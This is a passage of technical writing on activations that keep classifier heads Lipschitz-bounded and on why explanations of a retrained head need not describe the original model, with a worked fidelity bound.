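- **Absolute values.** The slope is always 1 or −1, so no gradient is lost. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combine an activation of this type with orthogonal weights in networks of one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet they improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.
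- **Sorting.** GroupSort, from Anil and colleagues, sorts the hidden values within small groups. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it also keeps the gradient's length. The common version sorts pairs, and it is weak in shallow networks. In the ∞-norm, Zhang and colleagues show that two such layers approximate the maximum of 2,048 numbers with a worst-case error of at least 0.4995.
- **Residual layers.** A layer of the form t − 2 · max(0, t) equals −|t|, so it has constant 1 even though it uses ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any function with one output and constant 1 on a bounded region.

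For a shallow head, the residual form or the absolute value is the easiest to adopt, since each changes only one layer.

### A retrained head is a different model

Concept methods such as ICE and CRAFT explain a model that is already trained, and the guarantee of Kůr and colleagues takes that model as fixed. Retraining replaces the original head g with a new head g′. The Lipschitz constant of g′ limits the distance between g′(z) and g′(ẑ), but it gives no information about g(z).

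Two equally accurate heads can rely on different latent entries. Heads P and Q agree on both images, but at (2, 0.5) gradient times input attributes P's score gap of 1 entirely to the second latent entry and Q's score gap of 4 entirely to the first. Someone who used an explanation of Q to account for a decision by P would name the wrong entry, even though Q has the better certificate.

We can connect the two heads by measuring how much they disagree:

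‖g(z) − g′(ẑ)‖ ≤ ‖g(z) − g′(z)‖ + L′ ‖z − ẑ‖,

where L′ is the constant of g′. Suppose that the original head has L = 4 and an image has a latent error of 0.5, so the original limit is 2. With L′ = 1, the second term is only 0.5, but if the heads' scores differ by 1.8 on that image, the total is 2.3. The first term also has to be measured for each image, so the limit no longer covers images we haven't seen.

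The objection no longer applies if the retrained head replaces the original in use, because the explanation then concerns the model that makes the decisions. But someone who is free to replace the model could more directly deploy the rebuilt model g(D(E(h(x)))) itself. Its fidelity error is zero by definition, so no Lipschitz constant is needed, though the reconstruction may reduce accuracy. Concept bottleneck models, which Kůr and colleagues include in their framework, go further by training the classifier from the start to predict from the concepts.
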